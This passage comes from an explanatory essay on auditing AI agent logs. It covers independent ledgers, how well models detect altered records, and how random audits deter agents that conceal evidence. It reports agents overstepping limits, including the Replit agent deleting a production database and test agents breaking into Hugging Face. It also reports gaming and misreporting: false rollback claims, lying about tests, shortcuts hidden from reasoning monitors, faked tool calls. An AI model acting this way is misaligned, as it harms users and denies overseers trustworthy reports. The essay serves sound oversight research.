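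Whether a pending refund belongs in D depends on the invariant. To find duplicates, the examiner should count a refund as soon as the provider creates it, because a second refund for R4 is already a problem while pending, and an operator may still be able to cancel it. To establish that customers got their money, the examiner should count only refunds that have succeeded.

Even a matched refund can fail later. Stripe says a bank can take up to 30 days to return a refund it couldn't deliver. Some bank-transfer refunds wait for the customer's account details, and Stripe marks them as failed if the details haven't arrived 45 days after the refund was created. If the harness logged success when it sent the request, that entry has no matching payment once the refund fails, and Metere's program would flag it as a forgery. The harness should log the failure as a new event, and the examiner should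 count the two entries together. For refunds that wait for account details, the examiner should repeat each period's check once the 45 days have passed.

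## Who wrote the record: readers, independent ledgers and disputed runs

The payment service's list can show that R4 has two payments, but not what the clerk asked for, what the model replied or what the agent tried first. In a dispute about those steps, the harness's record is often the only account. Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. Three frameworks came closest, with an append-only log that the framework writes itself, and one of those logs has a checksum.

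A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave the sixteenth partial credit, while the first model gave it none. People checked other parts of the audit but not these judgements. Most of the sixteen frameworks are coding agents, and four were nearly dormant, so a commercial payments product might keep a better record.

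The gaps in SWE-agent's records, described earlier, were common. When GPT-5.5 was the model, 19 of 28 saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses (9%) would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is one of them.

Dai and colleagues also added a hash chain to aider, another coding harness, and then made aider write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left the model's reply out of the record and 14 in which it added a sentence the model never produced.

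### What readers can tell from a record

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To measure this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, for up to seven minutes per run. Three language models and a group of volunteers then read the records and tried to identify the fault the agent was working on and judge whether anyone had altered the record. The models also had to quote their evidence. To test whether readers could detect alterations, Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or invented one item in each of 115 records.

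| Reader | Named the fault | Noticed an altered record | Wrongly flagged a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records helped the models find faults. With only the final code, the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs. The scores in the table may be a little too high, because human graders were stricter than the models that marked the answers.

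The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Each one classified its quotations by whether they rested on anything besides the agent's own words, and a mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage. Claude classed about 87% of its quotations as having such support, but the rule found support for 69%, so Claude overrated its evidence by 18 percentage points. DeepSeek overrated its evidence by 46 points and Gemini by 55. Depending on the model, between 4% and 15% of the quotations didn't appear in the material.

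The rule agreed with human judges on 82 of 100 sampled quotations, and it is lenient because it counts tool output that the harness itself filed. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from something written outside the harness, all of them from two documents the researchers had supplied: the failing test's output before the run and the code changes at the end. Before repeating the experiment on runs driven by GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points, and it did so by 30. An auditor who uses a model to read logs shouldn't rely on the model's judgment that a finding is well supported.

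The false-alarm rates matter as much as the detection rates. If an auditor gave Gemini 100 records, ten of them altered, it would flag eight or nine of the altered ones and about 38 of the clean ones, so roughly four in five warnings would be false. Given the same records, Claude would flag about five of the altered ones and four or five of the clean ones. These rates apply to careful alterations, because the researchers kept repairing their script until a strong model, shown both copies side by side, couldn't pick out the altered one more often than chance. Clumsier changes would presumably be easier to notice.

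Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 accurate ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 accurate ones. Claude rejected all 14 records with an invented sentence when asked about faithfulness, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

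### A ledger the harness can't write to

A harness can leave things out of its record, but it must call the model and act on its environment to do its work. Dai and colleagues put an independent ledger at those two points. On the model side, a proxy copies every request and reply that passes through it. On the environment side, a monitor records which processes start and which files change.

A process outside the harness's control writes the ledger. Its rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Another small program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, which exposes later edits. In the strictest tests, the sandbox's network had no route out except through the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs.

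To compare the two accounts, a program splits the record into units, each of which is a piece of agent text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. It then checks in both directions, much as the earlier check on payments does:

- A unit in the ledger but not in the record is an omission. If the model requested refund R9 and the harness left the request out, this check reports it.
- A unit in the record but not in the ledger is an invention or a rewrite. If the harness recorded a closing message that the model never sent, this "reverse check" reports it.

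Each record format needs its own rule, 15 to 26 lines long, for splitting the file, and a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message it passes back to the model.

The comparison has to be mechanical. When Dai and colleagues simply gave the ledger to the model readers, the share of faults the readers named changed by two points or less in the main runs. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the share Claude named fell by six points.

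| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Altered copies compared with their originals | 98 of 115 | Cannot be measured |
| Held-out records in five formats, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without later exemptions |
| Rules fixed before the runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
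| The same fixed rules, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The held-out test is good evidence that the checks find alterations, but its false-alarm figure is less reliable. The reverse check flagged 37 clean records when it used only the exemptions named in advance. After the researchers read the records and added more exemptions, it flagged only one.

The next test removed that doubt, because Dai and colleagues committed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. It may have missed a few, since SWE-agent refused replies in 19 runs. The rules were still strict enough to catch mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger from the wrong run, the check flagged every one.

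They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts, but copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked all 35 times. The check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times it appeared there. This is the same mistake as using an ordinary set to count R4's payments. After a one-line change allowed each ledger unit to match only once, the attacker failed in all 50 attempts of a second round. The stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, Cline.

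### When the model receives the same false result

A harness could give false information to the model as well as the auditor. Dai and colleagues built this case by changing a failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the record. The model side of the ledger then also contained the false result, so the two accounts matched, and a model reader with the ledger was misled.

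The falsification was detectable because the environment had separately logged the test's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. Of the 14 runs, 11 had a failing result to change, and the exit code contradicted the record in all 11. The 14 control runs produced no false alarms.

For a refund agent, the equivalent is a harness that receives "payment failed" from the payment service but passes "payment succeeded" to both the model and the log. A ledger of the model's messages would support the false log entry. Only the payment service's own records, or a copy of its reply taken before the harness received it, would show that the payment failed.

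The operator could also rewrite the ledger. Model providers may keep their own copies of each call, which can be used to check for this. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls. Each copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same findings when run on the copies.

This is strong evidence that the 708 listed calls were genuine, but weaker evidence that the list was complete. The researchers retrieved each copy by its identifier, so the comparison might miss a call that an operator had deleted along with its identifier. An auditor should also ask the provider for its own list of calls, or at least a total from its billing records. Customers lose this check if they have arranged for the provider to keep no prompts, or if they wait until the copies expire.

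### Disputes that the ledger leaves open

Suppose the log shows that Alice asked for a $250 refund on R8, but Alice says she asked for $25. The harness writes the model's prompts, so if it changed $25 to $250 before sending the prompt, the ledger would also contain $250. The reverse check doesn't read the harness's prompts, because no independent process observes what the user typed. Settling the dispute requires a record from the chat window or Alice's own copy of the message.

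The last tool output of a run has a similar gap. The harness normally returns each output to the model through the proxy, but it never returns the last one, and the ledger holds only the exit code of the process that produced it. A harness could therefore rewrite the details of the final payment receipt without the reverse check detecting it. The one rewrite missed in the 66-alteration test was of this kind.

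The experiments used five harnesses, short coding tasks and one operator, whom Dai and colleagues assumed to be honest. An agent that works for days will condense its history and resume after crashes, and its tools may run on other companies' servers. The experiments didn't test whether the comparison remains accurate under those conditions.

The design would also have to change to cover payments. If a harness crashes and then pays R4 again without calling the model, the model side of the ledger contains one request, and a log of processes and files may contain nothing about the second payment. The builder would have to route payment requests through a logging proxy too, or use the payment service's list for the other side of the ledger.

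### The agent's own words

An agent's closing message, explanations and written reasoning are another layer of the record. A ledger can prove that the model produced these words, but not that they are true.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which hosts such apps. The agent deleted the production database, the live copy the app used, despite instructions not to change anything without permission. Readers can compare the agent's statements with other evidence by using Lemkin's posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, reproduced by LatestLY.

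| What the agent told Lemkin | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| A rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database | Lemkin later wrote that the rollback worked |
| Reports about the app's unit tests | Lemkin wrote that the agent was "lying" about them |
| It had destroyed production data | Masad confirmed that the agent deleted production data |
| It had "panicked" | None outside the agent's own text |

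The agent correctly admitted the deletion but was wrong about the rollback. Lemkin could not have told from the wording which statement to believe. Replit's documentation would have helped, because according to The Stack it stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known about the recovery options. Either explanation makes the rollback claim equally unreliable for an audit.

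A false statement can also spread into later accounts. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* stated that the changes could not be rolled back, although it also reported Masad's statement that Replit had backups. The same thing happens inside a company if a harness changes a task's status to "unrecoverable" because the agent said so. The log should instead record that the agent made this statement, with a separate entry for the result of trying the rollback.

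#### Written reasoning under a training penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor may read it to learn why the agent did something. How useful that reasoning is depends partly on how the vendor trained the model. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that only satisfies the test.

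Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

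In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the affected run. That run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so its percentages may not carry over to released models. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

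An auditor can still use written reasoning as a lead. If the agent wrote that it was going to skip the fraud check on R8, the auditor has good reason to find out whether the check is missing. But if the agent wrote nothing about skipping it, the auditor still has to look for the fraud service's own entry. The auditor may also want to ask the vendor whether training ever penalised the reasoning text.

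### Why random audits depend on surviving evidence

No company can investigate every run in depth, so auditors usually pick a sample. Whether a random audit deters an agent from breaking rules depends on what the agent can do to the evidence first. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse an agent that chooses whether to take an authorised or an unauthorised action and how much to conceal.

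In simplified notation, let g be the agent's gain from the violation and k the cost of concealing it. Let d be the chance that an audit detects the violation after the concealment, and F the penalty. Auditing a share q of runs deters the agent if, for every available method of concealment,

q ≥ (g − k) / (d × F).

Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a violation and the penalty is 1,000. Without concealment, an audit detects half of all violations, so auditing 2% of runs is enough, because 10 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02. Now suppose the agent can give up 4 points to rewrite its command history, which cuts the chance of detection to 1%. Its net gain is 6 points, so the company would have to audit 60% of runs, because 6 / (0.01 × 1,000) = 0.6. If the agent can erase all the evidence for the same 4 points, the chance of detection is zero, and no audit rate or penalty deters it.

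Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold: the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn in advance which runs the company will audit, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. When an agent can easily erase the evidence, the provider has to reduce the gain from violations or make concealment harder.

More auditing also gives agents that still break the rules a reason to conceal more. Audits can then catch a smaller share of violators, so a falling catch rate doesn't prove that behaviour has improved.

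Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal security tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many agents already had the answers they needed but expected a check on how they had obtained them, and kept attacking other systems to defeat it. No such check existed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, but the evidence of the main violation survived. Gans and Holden attribute the failure to the other two conditions. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, and they had reason to learn about the grading method because it was fixed in advance.

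The model assumes that agents weigh penalties against gains, but real agents may not. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested AI models that could cheat on programming tests. The threat of a review deterred only one of the main models, while one sentence stating the rule stopped cheating in all of them. For some agents, a clear instruction may prevent cheating better than the threat of an audit, but the auditor still needs surviving evidence to find out whether it worked.

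The reward for stopping also matters, because an agent that can't complete a task legitimately and gets nothing for admitting it loses little by making an unauthorised attempt. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of training. After a penalty for visible cheating, simulated agents worked honestly on solvable tasks but hid their cheating on unsolvable ones, unless the reward for reporting an unsolvable task was high enough. The result assumes that agents know which tasks they can solve.

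For the refund agent, this means a truthful "refund not completed" should count in its favour. The company should also choose which runs to audit after they end, since the agent might be able to read a selection stored in advance. The agent shouldn't have write access to the evidence. Many coding agents can edit any file their user can, including the harness's log, so an outside ledger protects against a dishonest agent as well as a faulty harness.

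### Cost, privacy and trust

Dai and colleagues' ledger mechanism takes only about 230 lines of code, plus a rule for each record format. The ledger has to hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. Their own ledger took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version. Operating the ledger may be a larger burden, because the agent stops whenever the proxy does if the proxy is the only route to the model, and a new version of the harness may need new comparison rules.

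Reading records without a second account to check them against can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the research organisation METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. A mechanical comparison with a second account could have shown the investigators which passages to distrust before they began, though someone would still have had to interpret what the agents did.

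Privacy is a harder problem because a complete model-side ledger contains every prompt, including customers' names, complaints, account details and possibly passwords that a tool returned by mistake. The company has to protect this second copy, limit who can read it, and include it in every deletion request. It could instead store a keyed digest of each unit. An exact comparison would still show that a message was missing or changed, but nobody could recover the missing message from the ledger. Dai and colleagues tested only full-text ledgers.

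Using a ledger also means trusting whoever runs it. If the same administrators control the harness and the ledger, they can rewrite both. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) discusses a hypothetical company whose internal auditors use a second agent to recheck a purchasing agent's work. The paper gives this arrangement its lowest grade for independence, because both agents use the same family of models and someone with access to the host machine can rewrite their shared logs. A ledger has the same problem, so a separate team should hold it, with an anchor outside the company.

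The provider's copies are useful here, but less so when the provider also runs the agent, as OpenAI did in its own security tests. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, objects that "the record is produced by the suspects", which would then be true of both accounts. It also notes that companies routinely withhold evidence from the people they use it against. A customer who disputes a refund needs either the right to see the relevant ledger rows or an auditor both sides accept.

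For an agent that only issues small refunds, the payment service's list provides a second record of the effects that matter most, at little extra cost. A full ledger of the model's messages is easier to justify when disputes are about what the agent attempted or which instructions it received, as with an agent that assesses loans or has administrator access to other systems. A company can also start by keeping full text only for actions that need approval, provided that the proxy, not the harness, selects the messages.
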